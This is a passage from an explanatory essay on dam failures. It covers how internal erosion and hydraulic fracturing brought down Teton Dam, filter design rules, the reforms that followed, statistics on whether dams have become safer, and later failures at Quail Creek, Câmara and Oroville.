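At about 10:30 there was a loud burst, and water broke out of the face of the dam near the upper leak. Robison looked into the hole and saw a tunnel about 1.8 m across running straight back into the dam for at least 10 m. At 10:43 he telephoned the sheriffs of two counties and told them to alert residents. Two bulldozer drivers tried to fill the hole, but the ground gave way and both bulldozers fell in at about 11:20.

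A whirlpool had appeared in the reservoir at about 11 a.m., directly across from the hole, and other drivers were pushing rock into the whirlpool. At 11:30 a second hole opened just below the crest. The crest fell in at 11:55, and the reservoir poured through.

The water flooded about 780 square kilometres, drove some 25,000 people from their homes and did about $400 million of damage. GAO counts 11 deaths, and the Panel counts 14, including some it connects only indirectly with the failure. Far more people would surely have died if the dam had failed at night, or if Robison had not given an hour's warning. GAO found that the Bureau had no effective emergency plan, so the warning depended a good deal on his own judgment.

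Opening the main outlet that morning would not have helped. Both outlets together could release about 120 cubic metres per second, and the reservoir covered 8.5 square kilometres. Even with no river flowing in, the outlets would have lowered the water by about 25 cm in five hours.

### How internal erosion works

Internal erosion needs an entrance for water, soil that the water can carry, and an exit with no filter. It usually goes like this:

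1. Water flows through the soil, or along its contact with rock, and reaches an opening such as a crack.
2. It washes grains into the opening. If nothing holds the rest back, more grains follow and a small hole forms.
3. The soil above the hole is firm enough to act as a roof, so the hole stays open. It works its way back towards the reservoir, where the water pressure is higher.
4. The hole reaches the reservoir, or an open crack connected to it. Water now runs through a pipe instead of seeping between grains, and it scours the walls.
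5. The pipe grows until its roof falls in. The crest sinks, and water cuts down through the gap.

Teton's silt was unusually dangerous because it made both the second and third steps more likely. Chadwick and colleagues describe it as easily eroded but strong, which let large tunnels form before anyone could see them from outside.

The hydraulic gradient, which drives the water, is the drop in water level divided by the distance over which it occurs. At the level where the failure seems to have begun, the full reservoir stood about 31 m above the trench floor. Over the full 9 m width of the floor, this gives a gradient of about 3.4. Many dams have withstood a gradient of 3 or 4 where the core meets the rock, according to *Reconsideration of Failure Initiating Mechanisms for Teton Dam* (Leonards and Davidson, 1984). But if open cracks carried water up to one side of the grout cap and away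 from the other, the whole drop would occur over 0.9 m, giving a gradient of 34.

The last stages are quick because a bigger pipe erodes faster. At a fixed gradient, the drag of the water on the wall increases in proportion to the pipe's diameter. A pipe twice as wide also carries five to six times as much water. The flow from the upper leaks at Teton fits this pattern, rising from about 0.06 cubic metres per second at 9 a.m. to 0.4 at 10:30 and nearly 3 at 11.

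### How water can split the soil in a trench

The silt in the trench may also have cracked, giving the water a path through it. Fill in a trench settles under its own weight, but friction against the rock walls, which don't settle, holds some of it up. The soil at the bottom therefore carries less than the full weight of the fill above it, an effect engineers call arching.

The wall friction does not reduce the pressure of reservoir water arriving through a crack. If that pressure exceeds the stress holding the soil together, the effective stress falls to zero and the soil can split, which is called hydraulic fracturing. The split is usually vertical, because the horizontal stress is smaller than the vertical stress.

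A formula that engineers also use for grain silos gives an idea of the size of the effect. For a trench with upright walls, the vertical stress at the bottom is:

stress = (wB / 2Kf) × (1 − e^(−2Kfz/B)) + q × e^(−2Kfz/B)

Here w is the weight of a cubic metre of fill, B the width of the trench, z its depth, f the friction coefficient on the walls, and q the pressure from the part of the dam above the trench. K is the ratio of sideways stress to vertical stress.

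This example uses a trench 21 m deep and 20 m wide, which is close to the average width at Teton, with 19 m of dam on top. The fill weighs 19 kN per cubic metre, f is 0.6 and K is 0.5. The reservoir water stands 31 m above the bottom of the trench.

| At the bottom of the trench | Without arching | With arching |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stress | 760 kPa | 490 kPa |
| Sideways stress | 380 kPa | 240 kPa |
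| Water pressure | 304 kPa | 304 kPa |

The soil would be safe from splitting without arching, but arching lowers the sideways stress to about 60 kPa below the water pressure, and a silt with little clay has hardly any tensile strength to make up the difference. This result depends on K, which is hard to measure. If K were 0.8, the sideways stress would be about 306 kPa and the fill would probably hold.

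The Panel repeated this calculation in more detail by computer, using the real shape of the trench. It found that near the base, in the section of the dam that failed, the water pressure could have exceeded the sum of the sideways stress and the soil's tensile strength. Chadwick and colleagues add that bumps and overhangs in the rock would have caused further arching and lowered the stress more in places.

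### What started the leak

The Panel ruled out an earthquake. It also ruled out large ground movements, because an outlet tunnel through the right abutment had no unusual cracks. That left two possible causes, and both may have occurred. Water may have passed through unsealed rock just under the grout cap and washed a tunnel along the bottom of the fill, or the fill may have cracked, perhaps by hydraulic fracturing.

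The Panel had direct evidence for a leak under the cap. Its staff built small ponds on the trench floor beside the cap, and the water drained under it at several places near the failed section. The evidence for hydraulic fracturing came mostly from the computer model.

The Interior Department set up its own review group, drawn from five federal agencies. In April 1977 the group called cracking the most probable cause, and it was more critical of the construction than the Panel had been. It found that crews had left overhangs in the trench and accepted some fill that was too dry and loose. Workers had also stopped sealing the rock surface at about 40 m below the crest, which the designers learned only after the failure. The failure began at roughly that level, although nobody has shown that the unsealed rock caused it. *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam* explains that the contract included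 no payment for sealing the surface, so crews used whatever concrete and grout they had left over from other jobs.

These findings don't really contradict the Panel's view that the design was to blame. According to a technical analysis accompanying the group's report, the construction faults would probably not have mattered if the dam had had a proper defence against erosion.

The group then had the surviving left side of the dam dug out, removing about 670,000 cubic metres of fill to look for cracks and erosion tunnels. The diggers found none, apart from cracks that the investigators' own drilling and tests had made. Unexpectedly, they found thin layers of the core soaked with water, some so wet that it seeped out. These "wet seams" were usually no more than 10 cm thick. They were looser than the surrounding silt and let through about ten times as much water. In 1980 the group concluded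 that the leak had started either along the rock and the top of the grout curtain or through a loose, permeable layer of this kind on the right side.

Leonards and Davidson were not satisfied with any of these explanations. They argued that a good one must explain why the dam failed on the right, although the trench and the cracks on the left were much the same, and why it failed within 50 days of the water reaching the critical level.

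They also questioned the Panel's stress calculations. The Panel had based the soil properties in its model on a borehole on the left side, where drilling water suddenly drained away. The Panel assumed that the water had split the soil there, but excavation later revealed no trace of a split. In the one hole the Panel drilled and tested without trouble, the model predicted fracturing at about 306 kPa, but the soil still held at 373 kPa. Three more holes drilled later did not fracture either.

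Bolton Seed, a member of the Panel, and Michael Duncan had already addressed some of this. Laboratory tests in California suggested that hydraulic fracturing starts from a flaw, such as loose soil beside a crack in the rock, and that the pressure needed depends on how fast the water rises. Seed and Duncan concluded that fracturing could have happened in only a few parts of the trench, where the soil, the cracks and the stress were all unfavourable. If so, engineers can learn little about a weak spot from a borehole in sound fill elsewhere.

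Leonards and Davidson proposed that crews had left a layer of dry, loose silt all the way across the trench on the right side. In their account, the layer shrank when reservoir water reached it, and the fill above arched over it, reducing the stress on the layer. Water then split the soil along the layer's surface and rushed through to open cracks on the far side. In the compaction test records, they found only one place in either trench where the results suggested a continuous dry layer, and it was in the section that failed.

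The explanation is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. The two engineers infer the supposed layer from ten test results, which they admit are too few to be conclusive. When they wetted a sample of Teton silt and stopped it from shrinking, the stress in it fell by 15 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a silt from Nebraska. They may also be too strict in requiring an explanation to distinguish the left side from the right, because the left side may only have been slower to fail. Water had already seeped partway across the fill in the left trench, and in a few places it had crossed the grout cap. Davidson worked for the Bureau, but he and Leonards still called it a serious error to design the dam without filters and leave cracks unsealed.

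The flood carried away the only soil that could have shown which leak came first, and the Panel thought it would probably never be possible to tell. But everyone who investigated agreed that the designers should not have placed erodible silt against open cracks without a filter.

### Fontenelle and Ririe

The Bureau had nearly lost Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming in a similar way eleven years earlier. The 42 m high dam stood on sandstone and shale with wide vertical cracks. The designers relied on a grout curtain under a narrow concrete cap and put no filter in the trench. Erosion damaged the dam and the fill around its outlet four times between May 1964 and July 1965. Engineers in Denver treated these as minor slips and had the crews replace the lost soil.

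On 3 September 1965 water washed out a large part of the dam beside the spillway. The reservoir held about 370 million cubic metres, more than Teton's full capacity. The operators opened all three outlets and lowered the water by more than a metre a day until the erosion stopped. This worked because the outlets were large and the hole grew slowly enough to give them time.

Kenneth Lane of the Army Corps of Engineers visited that November. He wrote to the Bureau's chief engineer that seepage had entered through cracks in the rock and carried away the soil resting on them. After his return, one Corps district added filters to the trenches of every dam it was designing or building.

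The Bureau did much less with the same advice. Its 1967 published account placed the weak spot in the abutment "and not in the embankment." *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, which draws on interviews with former staff of both agencies, found that the Bureau changed none of its designs or practices. Many of its designers had heard that something had gone wrong at Fontenelle but did not know what. The study also found some signs that people in the Bureau hid the details.

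GAO focused on a different lesson of Fontenelle. The Bureau itself had recognized that it needed to control how fast a reservoir filled, but at Teton it filled the reservoir while the outlet it needed for that control was unfinished.

GAO compared Teton with Ririe, a 77 m dam that the Corps was building nearby at the same time. Ririe also had a core of silt and stood on cracked volcanic rock, but the Corps used several defences against seepage. Crews brushed cement into the cracks and filled larger holes with concrete. Behind the core they placed a sand filter and then a gravel drain, so that any water leaking through the core could drain away. When excavation showed that the rock was worse than expected, the Corps stopped for a year and redesigned the dam. This added $4 million to a project that should have cost $11 million. Ririe has performed well ever since.

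The comparison is imperfect because clay had filled most of the cracks in the rock at Ririe, and its reservoir is less than a third the size of Teton's. But Ririe shows that engineers in the same region and years knew how to build on such rock and were willing to pay for it.

The engineers at Teton were under pressure to keep costs down. Environmental groups had gone to court to stop the project, partly over its costs and benefits, and the government itself estimated that it would return only $1.75 for each dollar spent. In 1974 designers proposed spraying the trench walls with concrete, but someone turned the idea down without recording why. Inspectors doubted that crews could compact soil properly in such a narrow trench. The principal designer had little chance to hear their doubts, because he spent a total of 16 hours at the site during construction.

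### What a filter has to do

A filter is a layer of sand or gravel with gaps small enough to hold back the soil behind it and large enough to let water through. Engineers describe it by D15, the grain size that 15 per cent of the filter is finer than by weight, because these smaller grains control the size of the gaps. For the soil they use d85, the size that 85 per cent of it is finer than, and d15. The classical rule, which goes back to Karl Terzaghi, has two parts:

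- To hold the soil, D15 must be no more than 4 or 5 times d85.
- To let water out, D15 must be at least 4 or 5 times d15.

The filter only has to catch the coarsest grains of the soil, because these then hold back the finer ones.

In the 1980s James Sherard and Lorn Dunnigan tested whether filters would also work if the core had already cracked. They made a small hole through a sample of soil, placed it against a filter, and forced water through at high pressure. With a fine enough filter, the first grains to wash out of the hole sealed its end, and the erosion stopped. Their limits depend on how much of the soil is finer than 0.075 mm, the size of the openings in a standard sieve:

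| Share of soil finer than 0.075 mm | Largest D15 for the filter |
|---|---|
| more than 85% | 9 × d85 |
| 40 to 85% | 0.7 mm |
| 15 to 40% | between 0.7 mm and 4 × d85, in proportion |
| less than 15% | 4 × d85 |

Leonards and Davidson report that 75 per cent of a sample from one of Teton's wet seams was finer than 0.075 mm. That puts it in the second group, so the filter's D15 should be no more than 0.7 mm. The classical rule gives a similar answer. The soil's d85 must be larger than 0.075 mm, so a D15 of 4 × 0.075 = 0.3 mm is certain to satisfy the rule.

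Ordinary clean concrete sand has a D15 of about 0.2 to 0.5 mm, and much of it would therefore have been suitable. A gravel with a D15 of 5 mm would be seven times too coarse, and an open crack 13 mm wide would not hold back any soil. *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam* adds that engineers today would class the silt as dispersive, meaning its particles separate and float off even in still water. Current American guidance lowers the limit to 0.5 mm for dispersive soils in this group.

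A filter must also contain very little silt or clay, so that it will slump into a crack and close it. The sand and gravel behind Teton's core was fine enough to hold back the core's silt, but it contained too much silt or clay itself. After the flood, what remained of it stood in a vertical face, whereas clean sand would have slumped.

Leonards and Davidson doubted that filters and sealed cracks would necessarily have saved Teton, since nobody knew how the leak began. The later tests largely remove that doubt for filters, because a filter that stops erosion from an open hole should work whether the hole came from poor grouting, hydraulic fracturing or a layer that shrank. But the filter has to lie across the water's path, so at Teton it would have had to cover the downstream wall of the trench as well as the back of the core.

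### What changed

Filters and drains became standard in large American earth dams, including those on good foundations. The Panel mainly advised designers to assume that some water would get through and to make it harmless. Before placing a dam's core, builders now also clean the rock beneath it, fill cracks in the rock with grout or concrete, and cut back steep faces and overhangs that could cause arching. Many already did this before Teton failed. The Corps had used filters in its dams since the early 1960s, and the classical filter rule was older. The failure mainly made the Bureau adopt methods that engineers elsewhere had tested, and discouraged others from leaving them out to save money.

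The Bureau changed quickly in other ways. Before GAO finished its audit, the Bureau had announced that outside consultants would review the design of every storage dam. GAO asked it to make this a permanent rule and to send its designers to the site often. It also asked for more instruments, better inspections during filling, and outlets that were ready when needed. GAO also criticized the Corps, which had not always used outside reviewers and had gaps in how it monitored new reservoirs. The Bureau later set up a dam safety office and reviewed its older dams. At Fontenelle, in the late 1980s, it built a concrete wall down through the dam and into the rock.

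Federal law changed more slowly. California had supervised its cities' dams since 1929, but federal agencies still largely checked their own. Congress had passed a dam inspection act in 1972, after a coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia failed and killed 125 people, but had provided little money to carry it out. On 23 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered every agency responsible for dams to review its practices. That November another dam failed, in Georgia, and Carter ordered the inspections under the 1972 act to begin. In 1978 Congress gave the Bureau money to repair its unsafe dams. The first federal guidelines for dam safety, issued in 1979, called for independent reviews and emergency plans. Teton clearly prompted the April order and the repairs, but the Georgia failure did at least as much to prompt the inspections.

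The Bureau also began to list the ways each dam could fail, a practice now called potential failure modes analysis. Engineers, geologists and operators go through the records together and describe each possible failure as a chain of events. For Teton, one chain would be that the reservoir rises, water enters the cracks and reaches the silt, no filter stops the soil from moving, and nobody notices in time to lower the water. The team then considers how likely each step is and what could interrupt it. Calculations of strength or stability don't do this, because they cover only the kinds of failure someone has already thought to calculate. In the early 2000s, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began requiring such reviews for many of the dams it oversees.

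A list of possible problems is only useful if someone is responsible for resolving them. According to the Interior Department's review group, Teton's designers listed many possible problems and alternative designs early on, but the group could find no record of how the problems had been resolved. Engineers who worked on the design later said they had assumed somebody else had taken care of the problems because they were in the report.

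## Whether dams became safer afterwards

Large dams fail far less often than they did a century ago. About eight in every 10,000 failed each year between 1901 and 1925, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 a year since 2000. All four disasters happened during this decline, but dam building also changed in many other ways, so lessons from the disasters may not be the only cause. Some later dams have also failed in ways that engineers already understood.

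### What the failure counts show

The main international list of dam failures comes from ICOLD. Its Bulletin 99, published in 1995, listed 179 failures, and the update by ICOLD (2019) lists 322, the most recent in May 2018. ICOLD counts a dam as failed if water escapes uncontrolled, or if the dam, its foundation or its abutments lose their integrity completely. With a few exceptions, the list covers only dams more than 15 m high, or more than 5 m if the reservoir holds over 3 million cubic metres. It includes Vajont, where the dam still stands, but leaves out mine-waste dams and accidents to spillways and gates.

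The biggest gap in the data is China. ICOLD found Asia's share of failed dams far out of line with other continents, so it removed 23,841 Asian dams and 11 failures from its statistics without naming a country. Both numbers match China, which has 23,841 large dams according to Sustainability Times and 11 failures on ICOLD's full list. *Using the DEMATEL-VIKOR Method in Dam Failure Path Identification* puts the number of Chinese failures much higher, at 3,520 between 1954 and 2016, counting both large and small dams. One was Banqiao, which a typhoon flood destroyed in 1975. Its failure killed many more people than the St. Francis, Malpasset, Vajont and Teton disasters combined.

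For the rest of the world, ICOLD's figures are:

| Year built | Large dams | Failed by May 2018 | Share failed | Share failed by age five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1900 | 1,588 | 67 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 73 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 41 | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 73 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 32 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| after 2000 | 2,641 | 10 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

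The last column is an estimate that combines ICOLD's counts with its figures for how many failures came during construction, first filling or the first five years. It is the fairer comparison because older dams have had longer to fail. Early failures were ten times rarer among dams built in 1976–2000 than among those built in 1901–1925, but they have since become more common. If dams built since 2000 had failed as rarely in their early years as the previous generation, there would have been four or five failures instead of ten. ICOLD suggests that the internet has made failures easier to find, which may be right, but ten failures are also too few to rule out bad luck.

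A dam-year is one dam standing for one year. If owners built dams at an even pace within each period, ICOLD's counts imply about 8.0 failures per 10,000 dam-years in 1901–1925, 2.9 in 1926–1950, 2.3 in 1951–1975, 1.0 in 1976–2000 and 0.7 since then. These rates, which ICOLD does not give itself, cover about 1.7 million dam-years.

*The statistics of embankment dam failures and accidents* (Foster, Fell and Spannagle, 2000) is the standard work on causes. It covers large earth and rockfill dams up to 1986, excluding dams in China and Japanese dams from before 1930. Foster and his colleagues counted 136 failures in about 300,000 dam-years, or 4.5 per 10,000 dam-years. Robbins and Griffiths (2018) cite their finding that internal erosion caused 46 per cent of the failures. Only overtopping, where water runs over the crest and cuts the dam away, caused more.

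Counts of American dam failures differ widely between sources. Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, included dams of every size and any uncontrolled release of water. They estimated 2,694 failures in 5,628,516 dam-years, or 4.8 per 10,000, after adding 6 per cent for old, unrecorded failures. The rate falls from 12.0 for dams built before 1920 to 1.9 for those built between 1950 and 1970, then rises to 14.4 for those built after 1990. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better reporting, and they describe all their rates as rough orders of magnitude. The National Performance of Dams Program's *Dam Failures in the U.S.* lists only 1,645 failures from 1848 to 2017, of which 99 were at dams 15 m high or more.

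### Other reasons for the decline

Dams are most likely to fail when they are new. In the American data, their failure rate is 18 per 10,000 dam-years in the first five years and 2.6 between the ages of 20 and 50. The failure rate in a country that stopped building dams would therefore fall to about a seventh of its earlier level over a few decades, even if its engineers had learned nothing.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, construction of large reservoirs has fallen by more than 90 per cent since its peak in the 1970s, and failures have fallen almost in proportion. The paper estimates that between 394 and 608 large reservoirs failed from 1965 to 2020. Throughout that period, the total number of failures since 1965 stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of the total number of dams built since 1965, or about 0.7 per cent without China.

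This is the most serious challenge to the idea that dams got safer, because it suggests that a new dam in 2010 was about as likely to fail as a new dam in 1970. But in ICOLD's figures, the share of dams failing by age five halved between the dams of 1951–1975 and those of 1976–2000. The Waterloo researchers also had to estimate the Chinese failures, and a cumulative ratio is slow to show any change. Still, much of the fall in failures per dam-year clearly comes from the ageing of dams that have already survived first filling.

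The worst dams also drop out of the count when they fail, which ICOLD gives as one reason it found no failures caused by weak structures after 2000. Hydrologists now have longer flood records and better methods than in 1920, so newer dams have bigger spillways.

Gaps in reporting can distort the trend in either direction. Forgotten failures from the 19th century make the past look safer than it was, and unreported failures today do the same for the present. A United Nations University study described by PreventionWeb found more than 170 failures between 2015 and 2019 and a steep rise since 2005. ICOLD lists only 40 from 2001 to May 2018, so the two must be counting very different events.

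### How much the four disasters can take credit for

If engineers learned mainly from these disasters, the kinds of failure they exposed should have declined more than other kinds. ICOLD's counts for earth and rockfill dams allow a rough test:

| Year built | Internal erosion failures per 1,000 dams | Overtopping failures per 1,000 dams |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1925 | 20 | 22 |
| 1926–1950 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
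| 1951–1975 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1976–2000 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| after 2000 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The rate of dam failures from internal erosion fell by about nine-tenths before Teton failed, so soil mechanics, better compaction and the early use of filters must explain most of the improvement. At the rate for dams built in the previous 25 years, dams built in 1976–2000 would have had about 17 such failures. They had 12, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate of failures from overtopping, which was not the lesson of any of the four disasters, fell more between the same two periods, partly because newer dams have had less time to face a great flood.

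The timing fits St. Francis better, since concrete and masonry dams built in 1926–1950 failed about a seventh as often as those built in the previous 25 years. But most of the improvement came from fewer failures caused by overtopping or by weakness in the dams themselves. The rate of failures that began in the foundation roughly halved, from 6 among 661 dams to 5 among 1,215. Only six such failures have occurred since 1950, too few to show whether Malpasset made any difference, and landslides like Vajont's are rarer still.

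The Bureau of Reclamation has the same difficulty with its own record of one failure in about 13,900 dam-years. The Bureau would most likely have had no failures or one in the decades after Teton, with or without the reforms that followed it.

Two other dam failures, at Skelmorlie in Scotland and above Dolgarrog in Wales in 1925, led to Britain's first reservoir safety law in 1930, according to Aberystwyth University's *Dam disasters of the 1920s made reservoirs safer* (2025). No British dam failure has killed anyone since, but *Concurrent risks of dam failure due to internal degradation, strong winds, snow* (2017) cites a review suggesting that the country had been lucky.

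So the figures support the claim that dams became safer, but they don't show that these four failures caused much of the improvement. The evidence that engineers learned from the failures comes from particular practices, such as checking reservoir slopes after Vajont. Three later cases show that those practices spread unevenly.

### Quail Creek, Câmara and Oroville

Quail Creek dike was an earth embankment about 24 m high that closed a low gap beside a reservoir in south-west Utah. It was a few years old when it failed, just after midnight on 1 January 1989. The rock under it had open joints and contained gypsum, which dissolves in water. The foundation leaked from the first filling, and crews grouted it several times, which reduced the leaks for a while. But the builders had placed erodible soil on the rock without sealing the joints or adding a filter. Water running between the rock and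 the soil carried the soil away, and the reservoir broke through. Officials had evacuated people beforehand, and nobody died.

The state's investigators mainly blamed the lack of protection against this erosion, protection that Teton had also lacked. ASDSO's *The Study of Past Dam Failures and Incidents is Essential*, from the association of American state dam regulators, lists the two together as failures that geotechnical engineers need to know. Quail Creek's designers worked in a neighbouring state, years after the Panel published its report on Teton. The repeated grouting also resembles the repairs at Fontenelle, which did not address the cause.

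Câmara, a concrete gravity dam 50 m high in north-east Brazil, was completed in 2002 and failed in June 2004 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. A thin, clayey layer ran through the rock of the left abutment, roughly parallel to the valley side. Water got into this layer, the rock above it gave way, and the reservoir emptied through a hole under the concrete. The concrete above spanned the hole for 11 days before it collapsed too. The flood killed several people and drove about 3,000 from their homes.

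ICOLD classes Câmara as a foundation failure that was caused by poor design and happened in normal operation. The designers missed the lesson of Malpasset about loose blocks in an abutment, although Londe's method for testing them was about forty years old. The builders had apparently found the weak layer while excavating and treated only part of it. If so, they knew about the danger and misjudged it.

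On 7 February 2017, the main spillway failed at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States. Operators were releasing about 1,500 cubic metres per second down the spillway, a long concrete chute on the hillside, when part of its floor broke up. The spillway had carried larger flows before.

ASDSO's *Past successful dam performance does not guarantee future successful performance* describes how it happened. Water had leaked through cracks and joints in the chute since its early years. Drains ran partly inside the floor slab, leaving only about 18 cm of concrete above them. The joints had no seals, the anchors were short, and some of the rock underneath had weathered almost to soil. In 2017, fast-moving water got under a slab, lifted it, and then tore out the ground below.

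This kind of uplift is powerful when the water moves fast. Water that stops suddenly at the edge of a joint exerts a pressure of half its density times the square of its speed, which is about 310 kPa at 25 metres per second. A concrete slab 40 cm thick presses down with less than 10 kPa, so if even a thirtieth of the water's pressure spreads underneath, only the anchors can hold the slab down.

Operators cut the flow to limit the damage, and the reservoir rose over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside below the spillway so quickly that officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The dam held, and because only the spillways were damaged, even a more recent ICOLD list might leave Oroville out.

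The independent forensic team that investigated Oroville found that the owner, regulators and consultants had all failed over many years to recognise the weak design and poor rock. Staff at first thought the cracks and heavy drain flows were unusual, but came to regard them as normal. The state's dam safety division, which grew out of the law passed after St. Francis, had inspected Oroville regularly, and outside consultants had reviewed its potential failure modes several times without recognising the danger. Independent review was not enough because the reviewers relied largely on visual inspections and a good record and did not go back to the original geology and drawings.

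### Old dams and new knowledge

The engineers in these cases had the basic knowledge they needed. Textbooks covered filters, weak seams and uplift, and even the less familiar danger of fast water lifting a spillway slab had a precedent in 1983 at the Bureau of Reclamation's Big Sandy Dam in Wyoming. At Quail Creek and Câmara, designers failed to apply the knowledge to a new dam. At Oroville, some of it came after the dam was built, so someone had to go back and check whether a structure that had worked for decades met modern standards.

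It is harder to get old dams reviewed than new designs. A new design needs approval before construction starts, but an old dam can keep supplying water without a review, and a review may lead to expensive repairs. ASDSO found that human factors, including overconfidence and budget or schedule pressure, contributed to more than half of the 106 failures and incidents it studied. Knowledge about a particular dam can also be lost. River ice breached Spencer Dam in Nebraska in 1935 and badly damaged it in 1960 and 1966. The records were destroyed in 1966, and the staff changed. When ice caused the dam to fail in 2019, neither its owner nor its regulator knew much about the earlier damage.

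Most of the problem is in existing dams. ICOLD reports that 87 per cent of the failures on its list were at dams built before 1975, and that poor design remains the main cause of failure even in dams more than a century old. Nearly 30,000 of China's roughly 90,000 reservoirs are operating with defects, according to *Risk Analysis of Earth-Rock Dam Failures Based on Fuzzy Event Tree Method*. The American Society of Civil Engineers gave American dams a D+ in 2025, according to Florida State University's *FAMU-FSU research identifies U.S. dams at greatest risk of overtopping*. The university's researchers compared at least 50 years of water levels with crest height at 33 American dams and identified six with the greatest chance of overtopping, all large dams whose failure could kill people.

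The newest international figures come from ICOLD's updated list of failures, now published as a book (ICOLD, 2026), but the list ends in May 2018. It therefore omits the two dams above Derna in Libya, which failed in September 2023 and killed several thousand people.

A March 2025 study, reported in Down To Earth's *Newly built dams in low income countries failing increasingly*, used failure records and dam inventories from 1900 onwards. Its researchers expect about 23 large dams to fail between 2023 and 2035, many of them earth and rockfill dams built in the second half of the twentieth century. They also found that new concrete dams have become more reliable, but that new dams in low-income regions are failing more often than before, especially in monsoon areas. Those regions also have the most unused hydropower, so many of the next dams will probably be built there.

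## Why the profession could learn from these failures

Engineers could learn from the four disasters because each was a bounded failure, one whose worst damage spares the people and institutions that would learn from it. The floods destroyed valleys, but most of the laboratories, universities, courts and legislatures that dealt with the consequences were elsewhere.

### What limits the damage from one dam

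A broken dam can't release more water than its reservoir holds. The harm depends mainly on how far the water falls, the shape of the valley and how many people are in its path.

Rogers puts the contents of the St. Francis reservoir at 38,168 acre-feet, which is 47.1 million cubic metres and weighs 47.1 million tonnes. Suppose this water stood, on average, 40 m above the canyon floor at the dam. That figure is an assumption, but the average should be well over half the full depth, because a canyon is wider at the top and holds most of its water there. Then:

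energy released = mass × gravity × mean height = (47.1 × 10⁹) × 9.81 × 40 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ joules

This is the energy of about 4,400 tonnes of TNT, a little under a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Using a mean height of 30 m or 50 m would lower or raise the estimate by a quarter.

At the peak flow that Rogers calculates, the reservoir would have emptied in about 16 minutes, and then nothing more could feed the flood. The flood started 43 m deep in a narrow canyon, where it killed nearly everyone at the powerhouse settlement. It spread out in the wider Santa Clara valley, where 56 of the 140 workers at the construction camp survived. Farther down, it reached only the lower parts of Fillmore, Santa Paula and the other established towns. The water dropped another 500 m or so between the dam and the sea, far more than it fell at the dam. But that descent took five and a half hours, and friction with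 the ground used up most of the energy.

Teton Dam was taller than St. Francis, and its reservoir could hold more than seven times as much water. Spread evenly over all the land its flood reached, a full Teton reservoir would have been less than half a metre deep. The flood killed 11 people, far fewer than at St. Francis, mostly because it came by day and after a warning. Volume and height therefore limit how much damage a dam failure can do, but they are a poor guide to how many people it will kill.

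The harm from a dam disaster is bounded, but it can be large. A disaster at a bigger reservoir above a more crowded valley could kill many more people than any of these four did, and the flood from one dam can break others downstream. Still, the water runs downhill, stays mostly within its own river basin and stops at the sea.

### The death tolls and the capacity to recover

Even Vajont killed fewer than one in a million of the people alive at the time:

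| Failure | Deaths | World population (rounded) | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Francis, 1928 | at least 432 | 2.0 billion | 0.2 |
| Malpasset, 1959 | about 423 | 3.0 billion | 0.14 |
| Vajont, 1963 | about 2,000 | 3.2 billion | 0.6 |
| Teton, 1976 | 11 | 4.1 billion | 0.003 |

These figures measure the world's capacity to recover, not the worth of the lives lost. The damage was not limited for the people in the water's path. The Vajont wave destroyed Longarone, so most of the learning had to happen elsewhere.

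The share of the world's population killed is also a crude measure of how hard a disaster is to learn from, because learning depends on particular people and records. The St. Francis flood killed the damkeeper, who had watched the dam every day, and Coyne died a few months after Malpasset broke. Neither death stopped the investigators, because many other people knew how to build dams, and the drawings and survey readings were in offices that the water never reached. Learning would have been much harder if a disaster with the same death toll had killed most of the world's dam engineers and destroyed their archives.

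### What else the engineers needed

A flood destroys much of the evidence investigators need. At Malpasset it broke up the wedge of rock that had moved, leaving only a few small blocks. But Duffaut and Larouzée point out that it also stripped the valley sides of soil, plants and weathered rock, so geologists could see the ground far better than anyone had before. They easily followed the main fault to the opposite bank, where it had not been visible in the contours. In the dry spring of 1962 the ponds at the foot of the ruin emptied, and investigators then dug a small tunnel under the remaining concrete and found a wide crack in the rock.

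The other sites preserved different amounts of evidence. Engineers could match up the broken blocks at St. Francis and return to the slide at Vajont some twenty years later, but the flood at Teton carried away the soil they most needed to examine.

The evidence also had to reach people outside the owner's organisation who were free to disagree in public. At St. Francis, the ranchers' experts could inspect the canyon, and Rogers could return half a century later and correct the incomplete diagnosis of 1928. At Malpasset, lawyers for the builders and operators asked for the second panel of court experts. Duffaut and Larouzée say that it included a young professor of soil mechanics who was the only one to understand uplift fully. But Jean Goguel's geological report for the first commission was not published until 2010.

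After Teton failed, GAO could read the records of both the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. Its auditors compared Teton with Ririe and checked parts of the procedure at 17 other dams. Officials of both agencies agreed that the report was accurate, although it was highly critical of the Bureau. In the 1980s Leonards, who had disputed the Teton Panel's explanation, brought specialists together at Purdue University to review the failures at Malpasset, Vajont, Teton, and Baldwin Hills in California.

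According to ASDSO, engineers have shared case studies of failures in the trade press since the late 1800s. The association now offers more than 45 investigation reports and a database of over 1,300 failures and incidents, an incident being a problem that threatens a dam without destroying it. Every failure starts as an incident, so engineers can learn about a danger from a well-reported incident, without a flood. Teton's designers at the Bureau could have learned from Fontenelle in this way, but they never heard the details. The Chinese government kept the full story of the 1975 Banqiao failures secret for many years, so outsiders learned very little from the disaster at the time, even though the country's engineers and institutions survived it.

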